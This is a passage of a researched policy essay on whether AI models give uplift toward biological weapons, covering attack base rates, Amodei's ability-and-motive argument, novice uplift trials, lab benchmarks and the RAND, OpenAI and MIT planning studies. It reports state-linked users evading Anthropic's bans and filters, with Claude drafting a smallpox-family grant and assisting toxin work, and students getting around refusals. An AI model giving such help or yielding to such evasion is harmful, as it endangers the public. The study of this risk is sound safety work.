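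People who want to kill also have easier methods. In 2016 a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that those letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a professional biodefense researcher. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise, and asks whether he would choose a bioweapon over bullets if he could get one.

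### The forecast of 2008

Practitioners have also seen official warnings fail. The best known is in *World at Risk*, the December 2008 report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which the US Congress had set up. The report forecast that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commissioners thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Within a month, Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, publicly endorsed the forecast. The Arms Control Association called it controversial and reported that one of the commissioners, Henry Sokolski, had criticized it, although the commission described its assessment as unanimous.

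In a report card on the government's progress, the commission (2010) gave four grounds for the forecast. There was direct evidence that terrorists were trying to acquire such weapons. The weapons suited their tactics, because acquiring them takes little power relative to the damage they do. Groups such as al-Qaeda had the reach and organization to use them, and could make biological weapons if they recruited skilled scientists. Finally, the spread of nuclear material and biotechnology was increasing the opportunity "exponentially".

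The forecast biological attack did not come. The 2015 analysis, which runs to the end of 2014, records no fatal bioterrorism after the anthrax letters. The commission had made its forecast conditional, so a defender could say that the world acted in time. But in January 2010 its chairman and vice chairman wrote that the risk had kept growing and that the government had failed to grasp the biological threat. They called the country's inability to respond quickly to a biological attack the most significant failure they had found.

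The miss is a modest reason to trust skeptics over later warnings. Someone who gives an attack a 51 percent chance also gives a 49 percent chance of no attack, while a skeptic who put the chance of an attack at 5 percent would have given a 95 percent chance of none. The years without an attack were therefore about 1.9 times as likely on the skeptic's view.

The longer record is stronger evidence against the commission's forecast of just over 50 percent in five years, which amounts to about 13 percent a year. If the yearly risk of a major biological attack had been that high, the chance of getting through the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 without one would have been about 9 percent. The forecast also covered other weapons, so the rate it implied for biological attacks alone was somewhat lower, but it was probably still too high.

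The commission's first reason for its forecast was that terrorists were trying to get biological weapons. If that was right, they had the intent, and something else stopped them. A lack of ability is an obvious possibility, and AI might change that. Practitioners can reasonably cite the failed forecast to show that warnings run ahead of events, but it is weaker evidence that nobody wants biological weapons.

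### What a count of zero can prove

A record with no catastrophic attack in it cannot show that the risk is zero, but it does put a limit on how high the risk could have been. The usual method is to find the highest yearly risk at which so long a quiet period would still have a 5 percent chance. If the risk is the same each year and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of 50 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^50, where p is the yearly risk. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.058, or 5.8 percent a year. (Dividing three by the number of years gives nearly the same answer.)

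A risk of 5.8 percent a year would mean one attack with 100,000 deaths about every 17 years on average. The historical record makes a higher risk implausible, but it is consistent with a very wide range of lower figures, including nearly all those that experts argue about.

Surveyed experts have given estimates of 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent for the yearly risk, including accidents. The chance of 50 years without an event is 0.86 at 0.3 percent and 0.47 at 1.5 percent, so such a period is about 1.8 times as likely under the lower estimate. A reader who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should end up about 65 percent confident in the lower one, which is still close to undecided even though one estimate is five times the other.

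The 50-year span is arbitrary. It starts in about 1975, when the treaty banning biological weapons took effect, but it could as easily start with the anthrax letters or the end of the Second World War.

| Years without such an attack | Upper bound on yearly risk | Chance of the quiet at 0.3% a year | Chance of the quiet at 1.5% a year | How strongly the quiet favors 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.4 to 1 |
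| 50 | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 80 | 3.7% | 0.79 | 0.30 | 2.6 to 1 |

The longer span favors the lower estimate slightly more, but no choice of span settles which estimate is right. It would take about 250 quiet years to favor 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by 20 to 1. The starting point can also bias the result, because a count that begins just after an attack makes attacks look rarer than they are. Starting in 1945, for instance, leaves out Japan's biological attacks on China during the war.

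This arithmetic poses some difficulty for both sides. A practitioner can't confidently conclude from the empty record that the risk is tiny. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years has to explain why there is no hint of it in the past, and usually does so by arguing that the past will soon stop being a guide to the risk.

### The argument that ability is spreading

Amodei makes the fullest version of this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from an idea in a 25-year-old essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. He argues that few attacks happen as long as only highly trained people have the ability. In his example, a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague.

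Amodei argues that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause an epidemic probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He grants that there are rare exceptions, such as Ivins and the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But he thinks that even such people could not make or obtain a contagious agent.

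He fears that a sufficiently capable AI would break this correlation. Besides supplying facts, the model could act like technical support, guiding an average person through a long process and helping to fix what goes wrong, perhaps over weeks or months. The loner would then have a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint.

One objection to the claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated is that many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei answers in a footnote that if attacks are hard, only able people succeed, so the successful attackers will be able even if most of the people who want to attack are not. He predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, many less able people would start to act, as they already do with school shootings.

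If Amodei is right, the calculations from the quiet years are of little use, because they assume that the risk is the same every year, and the years before anybody had a capable chatbot would be poor evidence about the years after. Only three full calendar years passed between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025. Three quiet years put the upper bound on the annual risk at 63 percent, which is too high to rule out much.

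How much AI could raise the risk of a biological catastrophe depends on whether motive or ability is scarce. Suppose one person a year seriously tries to cause a catastrophe, with a 1 in 300 chance of success. Now suppose instead that 100 people a year try, each with a 1 in 30,000 chance. Both cases would produce about one catastrophe every 300 years, so nobody could tell them apart from the record of successes. If AI gave every attacker a 1 in 300 chance, the risk would not change in the first case, but in the second there would be a catastrophe about every three years.

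If AI instead tripled everyone's chance of success, the risk would triple in both worlds, however many people were trying. So Amodei's argument depends on AI lifting unskilled people to something like a fixed level of competence. The risk ratio from an uplift study isn't enough to establish this, because one also needs to know how well the people with AI did.

The practitioners' own figures can also support Amodei. Fifty years of American doctorates at today's rate would come to 500,000 people. If one of them, Ivins, became an attacker in the past 25 years, the rate per person is extremely low. But if 100 million people had the same ability and were no more inclined to use it, the same rate would produce about 200 attackers in 25 years, or eight a year. This is a rough illustration from a single case, and Ivins had access to a government laboratory, which a chatbot can't provide. Still, it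 shows that a very low rate among experts would be little reassurance if many more people had their ability.

### Would they do it?

Amodei says the best objection to his argument is one he has rarely seen, that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack might not choose to. This is odd, because the objection is close to the practitioners' main argument. Manheim and Batalis make it, and Lim's paper for the 2025 roundtable made it months before Amodei's essay.

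As he states the objection, most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable. Biological weapons might infect the person using them, don't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and can't easily be aimed at chosen victims. A process that takes months also requires more patience than most such people have. He adds that mass murderers tend to copy one another, so that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, with no change in technology to explain the shift.

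That last observation can support either side. If attackers copy what others have done, the lack of any successful biological attack is one reason few people attempt one. But the calm would then be fragile, since one widely reported success could give others something to copy.

Amodei thinks people's preferences are "very flimsy protection" against biological attacks. Motives can change, and ideological terrorists, unlike disturbed loners, will spend a long time on a plan, as the September 11 hijackers did. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would have reason to consider biological weapons, and such an attack only has to happen once. He notes that attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biology.

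He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of a major one once millions of people have had the ability for a few years. His view is therefore difficult to test by waiting, because a few more years without an attack would fit his expectations about as well as a skeptic's. It might become possible to tell the two views apart only after an attack had happened.

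There is little direct evidence about motive to support the practitioners' reply. The closest thing to a test is the growth in the number of biologists, which spread ability without attacks following. But the people who gained that ability had spent years earning a doctorate, and Amodei expects such people to be unusually restrained. Their record therefore can't show what would happen if people who hadn't gone through that selection gained the same ability.

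Other specialists disagree about how much AI has already changed biological risk. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that models like Claude have had a relatively limited net effect on it so far, according to Enikos. In the same account, Inglesby says a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a web search because the user can keep asking follow-up questions. He describes the danger in much the same way as Amodei, although he runs a health security center. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, put similar questions to over 100 national security specialists, who thought the main danger was that AI would make it easier for states and individuals with less skill to develop biological weapons.

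### The cases Anthropic reported in 2026

Until 2026 there was almost no public evidence of what people were trying to do with AI in biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had shared such evidence before.

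The users were working scientists, and all five cases involved getting around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. At least four had links to state institutions or funding. In one case, scientists sought help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, to be done at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third case was a grant application about how viruses in the smallpox family evade the immune system, and the remaining two concerned toxins and venoms.

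Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these people meant harm, and the same research can lead to vaccines and painkillers. The company argues that users who openly state a wish to do harm are usually unsophisticated, and that capable users will make their work look legitimate. It adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as was the case for thousands of staff in the Soviet program. This is plausible, but it also means that an outsider can't infer much from an innocent explanation or from the lack of a guilty one.

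News coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes "several potential plots" that the company disrupted. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it had not stopped all of the work. Its filters blocked the original requests about the mosquito-borne virus and kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. But Claude drafted the whole smallpox-family application in about an hour, and the toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filters are meant to keep novices from known weapons.

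Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips, in the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable potential for misuse.

Judging by their comments, two career biosecurity officials were more alarmed by the cases in the report than Anthropic was. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly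 using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the military institute's research was meant for weapons. The report presents the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers persistently evading Claude's controls, and "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude is making worse.

Governments may well have the intent that individuals seem to lack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But these states have had trained staff for decades, so the relevant uplift for them is how much AI speeds up experts, which has little to do with Amodei's loner.

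The five cases are only weak evidence against his claim that many malicious but unskilled people are waiting for the means to attack. None of the users was an amateur, and Anthropic might have been expected to include an amateur who got far, because it chose the most notable cases from eight months of monitoring. But the company's search for state-linked institutions would not have found one, and people with no training may use other companies' models or none at all. A better test would be to count how many untrained people ask chatbots for help with biological weapons, and how many persist after a refusal.

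## How far AI capability trends are trusted

Past weapons programs and attacks are a poor guide to when a chatbot will be good enough to act as the patient technical adviser Amodei fears. AI safety researchers look instead at how quickly successive models have improved, and many treat any reassuring study as provisional. Biosecurity practitioners mostly accept that the models have improved, but doubt that better answers will improve laboratory work nearly as quickly.

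### Why a null result has a short life

The argument for trusting AI capability trends starts with test scores. According to METR, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring more than twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test. METR also says that models now seem to beat most new biology benchmarks within months.

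AI has also passed some limits that skeptics once thought firm. According to Transformer, early skepticism about AI and biological weapons rested on the idea that a chatbot couldn't tell a malicious person anything a search engine wouldn't. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replied that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting everything synthesized in answer to a question and hunting for the pieces oneself, probably without success.

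Studies also take so long that the models they test are old by the time people read the results. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. By September 2026, researchers writing a new biology benchmark were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, several releases newer than any model the trial's participants used. Policy lags further behind, as one attendee complained at the 2025 roundtable, where experts were still working from 2024 papers about 2022 models. In response, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that the US government build a way to measure uplift quickly and track it over time.

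If a 2025 model helps novices, better models will probably help them too, unless their makers block that help. A finding of no uplift covers only the model tested and weaker ones, so it goes out of date as models improve.

How quickly a null result loses its value depends on what a reader expects from each new generation of models. Suppose a trial shows conclusively that current models don't help novices, and five generations follow with no new trial. A reader who gives each generation a 10 percent chance of being the first to help substantially should think it 41 percent likely that one of the five does, while a reader who gives each a 1 percent chance should think it 5 percent likely. Both agree that the trial is out of date, but only the first has much reason to worry about it.

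The best direct evidence that the Active Site result is becoming outdated comes from Rodriguez and colleagues. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled badly written questions much worse. They think studies with newer models could find more uplift. However, they began with a step that participants did entirely on a computer, because they expected chatbots to be particularly useful there. Better advice on that step doesn't show that novices would now finish the laboratory work.

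### The February 2026 study of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* provides some of the best evidence that untrained people can make use of AI's capabilities, at least when they work on a computer. Researchers from Scale AI (a company that tests AI models), SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

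Ten participants came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they answered questions from six sets: the Virology Capabilities Test, similar tests on human pathogens and on molecular biology, LAB-Bench, World Class Biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and most did one long task from the remaining two sets, Long-Form Virology and the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark.

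Participants with AI could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The researchers describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. This is a large gain, but the novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong.

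The table gives average scores in percent.

| Novices with AI against | Task set | Novices with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7 | 5.1 |
| | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 10.4 |
| | Agentic Bio-Capabilities (one coding task) | 77.8 | 16.7 |
| | Long-Form Virology | 53.4 | 58.2 |
| Experts without AI | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7 | 22.2 |
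| | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| AI models alone | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| | LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model) |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the study didn't measure how well they would have done with the same models. For someone worried about trained biologists, the performance of experts with AI is the more important comparison.

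These results are hard to reconcile with the early claim that chatbots add nothing to a search engine. The participants without AI had the whole internet and plenty of time, and they still got about 19 in 20 answers wrong. The one exception was Long-Form Virology, where AI made no difference, which may slightly support the skeptics. The researchers suspect this happened because they gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based. If so, much of AI's value on that task would have been in finding the right source. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence.

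The study has other weaknesses. Results on six of the eight sets rest on only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made them better than most novices at getting useful answers. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. Nearly 90 percent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, though this is weaker evidence than a direct test would be.

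The researchers conclude that AI may be lowering one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". They cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* on that barrier, but the book is largely about skills that written answers don't convey, and nobody in the study did laboratory work. The researchers say that how their results would carry over to a wet lab is an urgent, open question.

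### Why people score lower than the models they use

Both sides can cite the finding that models working alone often beat the people using them. On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored about half as high as a model did alone.

AI safety researchers tend to think this gap comes from how people use the models and will close with practice. According to the study, participants weren't getting the best the models could offer, and people are still learning to use them. Scale AI argues that risk depends on how well people work with a model as well as on the model's capability. METR makes the same point about the laboratory trial, where 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image to a chatbot, although pictures might have helped it diagnose a failed experiment. On this view, uplift would grow as people got used to the models, even if the models stopped improving.

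Some details of the study support this. On most of the sets, people with AI scored higher as they spent longer on a question, while the scores of people without it hardly changed. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. About 83 percent tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

Skeptics can read the same gap as proof that a model's score doesn't transfer to people. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language, and that people treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to a novice. A novice may not know what to ask, or which of two answers to believe. Participants in the February study were also badly overconfident. Those with AI were right only about 45 percent of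 the time when they said they were completely sure. People learn much less from practice if they can't tell when they have made a mistake.

Novices with AI did far better on computer tasks than novices without it, so part of the models' ability did transfer, and the strong version of the skeptical reading is wrong about those tasks. The optimistic version may still fail in the laboratory. On a test, a person can close the gap with the model by copying its answer, which is probably why deference helped. Laboratory work requires the person to carry out the advice, notice what happened and describe it accurately enough to get useful advice on the next attempt. Practice could therefore close the whole gap on benchmarks and leave a large one in the laboratory.

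Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials train participants more intensively to use AI. If the trained novices did much better at lab work than untrained novices using the same models, that would favor the first reading. If they improved only on written questions, that would favor the second.

People clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers take this as a sign that human judgment helps on less structured questions. But a few participants had found the full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early, so the human advantage may not be real.

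### Why bench success may not follow the scores

Olvera writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that practitioners look at the factors that most limit anyone trying to make a biological weapon. To them, a steadily rising AI score matters only if the test measures one of those factors.

*AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* multiplies the chances of success across a project with seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, for a total of 0.8 percent. The same example can show what happens as models improve. If AI eventually made three of the steps certain, the total would rise eightfold, to 6.3 percent. The risk would then stop rising until something changed the other four steps, even if test scores kept improving.

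In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina accepts that AI has sped up tasks that once took years of training. She adds that these advances depend on physical work with dangerous organisms, which will remain necessary "for the foreseeable future". Some practitioners remember similar predictions that other technologies would reduce the skill needed for biological work.

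New benchmarks that resemble laboratory work more closely give the practitioners some support. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench*, a different test from LAB-Bench, from 20 decisions in the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave AI agents (systems that can carry out a task over many steps) the records that existed at the time and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

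The scores are low partly because the test's developers reworked any task that an AI system solved too easily. They also found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a model had the relevant knowledge. This seems similar to the gap in the novice study, except that here the agent fails to use what the model knows. Because the test is new and each agent ran each task once, the results describe performance in late 2026 but don't show a trend.

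OpenAI has also tried to test models on something closer to daily laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 tasks on reading raw experimental data, and reports gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as well as remaining weaknesses. OpenAI says it made the test because the images in existing benchmarks often come from published papers and may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. The test is a real step toward laboratory work, but it has models interpret data from experiments that someone else has already done.

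Jia and colleagues answer the practitioners by dividing tacit knowledge into separate skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years, by their estimate. If they are right, the skills that a chatbot can't supply are the ones people learn fastest. Expert judgment takes the longest to learn, and it is the kind of skill that troubleshooting benchmarks are meant to measure.

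The argument is strong against treating laboratory skill as a single barrier, but two results are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Only about 1 in 17 participants had completed the core tasks after eight weeks in Active Site's laboratory. The best agents of September 2026 also still did poorly at expert judgment, which includes choosing the next experiment.

Another of Olvera's objections would hold even if AI made bench work much easier. AI's help with planning and logistics also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, and she thinks those suit almost any attacker better. A general rise in capability might therefore not make biology more attractive relative to the alternatives. This is less reassuring about someone who specifically wants to start an epidemic, since none of the other weapons can do that.

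### Agents and automated laboratories

The objection that gains in AI test scores won't carry over to physical lab work assumes that a person has to do that work. AI safety researchers reply that AI agents are starting to run the software and robots are starting to handle the materials.

Specialized biology software usually takes expertise to operate. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, tested whether AI agents could operate it instead. Seven models answered questions about which program suits a given purpose, and many scored around 80 percent. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. In two case studies the agents could run the software, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data or made errors when working on their own. Giving an agent more biological detail didn't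 reliably help. Leading companies' models also refused many requests involving dual-use work.

The agents lowered the skill needed for some computer work in early-stage research. If Olvera's account of the limiting factors is right, most of the difficulty lies elsewhere.

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did involve physical work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a standard test protein. GPT-5 designed the experiments, software checked that the robots could carry them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the protein cost $422 a gram, down from the previous best published figure of $698. The companies say people only had to prepare, load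 and unload materials while the experiments ran.

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that scientists chose the problem, the goal and the limits of the experiments. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when they gave GPT-5 internet access, data tools and a paper on the record to beat. The scientists also improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model.

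The project shows that robots can do a great deal of careful liquid handling without skilled hands, one of the skills practitioners say beginners take longest to learn. It is much weaker evidence about the unpredictable living organisms that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind, because the method makes proteins without growing cells. The company that owns such a laboratory can also see what its customers ask it to do, so this kind of automation might reduce the skill an attacker needs while making it harder to work unobserved.

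Ginkgo's co-founder, Reshma Shetty, told Buntz that she doubts biology will ever stop needing laboratory experiments. Practitioners sometimes say similar things, but her remark is about whether computer models can replace experiments, and it leaves open whether robots can replace the people who do them. Olvera lists automated laboratories among the developments that could reduce the competence an attacker needs, so there is less disagreement about the direction of change than about how soon it will matter.

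Concern about AI agents and biological weapons is, for now, about future risk. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. It argues that the question is whether agents reduce practical obstacles for people who already intend harm.

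### What would show a trend at the bench

Measuring a trend in bench results requires several trials that differ only in the AI models. The tasks, the kind of participants, the time allowed and the internet available to the comparison group would all have to stay the same. Keeping the internet the same is difficult because search engines keep adding AI.

METR proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check the benchmark tests that companies run on every model. It also suggests a continuous trial, with researchers recruiting participants as new models come out. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. If the older model were still available, researchers could give one group a mid-2025 model and another a 2026 model in the same trial and measure the change directly.

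Repeating Active Site's trial at its original size would probably reveal a large improvement in the models, but could easily miss a gradual one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the original had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of Active Site's internet-only success rate. About 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, an example METR uses.

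Almost no data supports either the trend that AI safety researchers expect in laboratory work or the plateau that practitioners expect. As of early November 2026, no public trial had tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. Active Site's trial provides one usable data point, and the earlier public trials were mostly too small or too short to provide another. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of old and new models comes closest to a second, but it measures the models' advice, not what people did with it.

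Even a clear trend would not translate directly into risk. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would conclude that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak had doubled.

More money for such work may be coming. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's share would pay for more than 50 trials that each cost as much as Active Site's, although METR says the main shortage is people who can run them.

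## The planning studies of 2023 to 2025 and their two readings

Until Active Site ran its laboratory trial, most of the argument over uplift concerned planning studies, and four of them did much to shape it. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at MIT. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND study in which teams wrote attack plans with or without AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) covered a trial of GPT-4, and Anthropic published planning trials of its Claude 4 models in 2025.

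| Study | AI models | Participants | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and others | Three groups of three or four | None | No comparison with the internet alone |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | 15 teams, 12 of them in the main comparison | Viability, 1 to 9 | 3.52 with the internet only, 3.30 with AI |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Accuracy, 1 to 10 | Experts gained 0.88 points, students 0.25 |
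| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Percentage score on a rubric | 25 with the internet only, 42 with Sonnet 4, 63 with Opus 4 |

AI companies have since replaced all of these models several times over.

### A warning without a comparison group

In the MIT exercise, students with no scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer and reported its findings at the end. The chatbots named viruses that specialists consider threatening and answered questions about how scientists obtain them, though they left out an essential requirement for one virus. Two of the three groups had to get around occasional refusals, and the third met none.

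Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make viruses that could cause a pandemic "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". They acknowledged that no chatbot could yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic, but attributed this mainly to how little the public knows about which viruses could cause one, and less to the limits of the models.

That explanation depends on what one already believes holds attackers back. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who conceived the study, thinks the critical thing attackers lack is knowledge of the right virus, so he sees a machine that spreads knowledge as very dangerous. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) starts from a similar view. It suggests that Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist may have failed partly because he misunderstood a basic fact about the organism he was working with, which a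 chatbot could have explained. Someone who shares Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of the weapons programs would instead see students collecting facts when a lack of facts had never been the main obstacle.

The exercise had no group with only the internet, so it didn't measure uplift and couldn't show which of these views was right. The students could also use search engines on their own devices. Soice and colleagues describe it as a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. They published it because they thought the results were concerning enough to justify action, including outside testing of models before release. They also proposed removing the riskiest papers from the models' training data, and estimated that less than 1 percent of the biomedical literature accounts for nearly all the danger.

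### RAND's null result

Mouton and colleagues added the missing comparison with teams that had only the internet. Their main experiment had 12 teams of three, which usually included someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of chatbots. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios. One had only the internet, one also had an AI model the researchers call LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

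Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans. The viability score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores, which penalizes a plan that is strong on one and weak on the other. Teams with AI averaged 0.22 points lower than teams without it (p = 0.64). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so the study is compatible with a modest gain. But even a gain of 0.8 would have left the average plan at about 4.3, below the minimum of 7 for a satisfactory plan. None of the 15 teams reached 7.

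Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, and that the models' worrying answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet. In support, they noted that only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks in 50 years were biological. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology similarly found that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk because they offered no information beyond what was on the internet (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*).

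The teams' accounts make the null result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and one team gave up on it and used Google. Its score therefore measures a model with its safeguards on and is a poor guide to the model's knowledge. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team that was generally pleased with LLM B received the lowest score of the 12. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* later suggested that plausible wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do, because they raise users' confidence while wasting their effort.

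Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. Two extra teams with little experience of either biology or chatbots had AI and came last and third from last among the 15. An extra team of chatbot specialists came first, but it seems, from the logs, to have done well by reading the scientific literature carefully. Its plan also skipped a scoring discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

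Mouton and colleagues give three possible reasons for the null result. Their volunteers may not have resembled real attackers, the design may have prevented anyone from writing a viable plan, or attacks may simply be very hard to plan. They acknowledge that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. A practitioner who already thinks attacks are very hard will favor the third.

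### OpenAI's mild uplift

OpenAI published its trial in the same month as the commission's verdict. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of the experts and half of the students to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet, so each of the four groups had 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

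Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. Each task also concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

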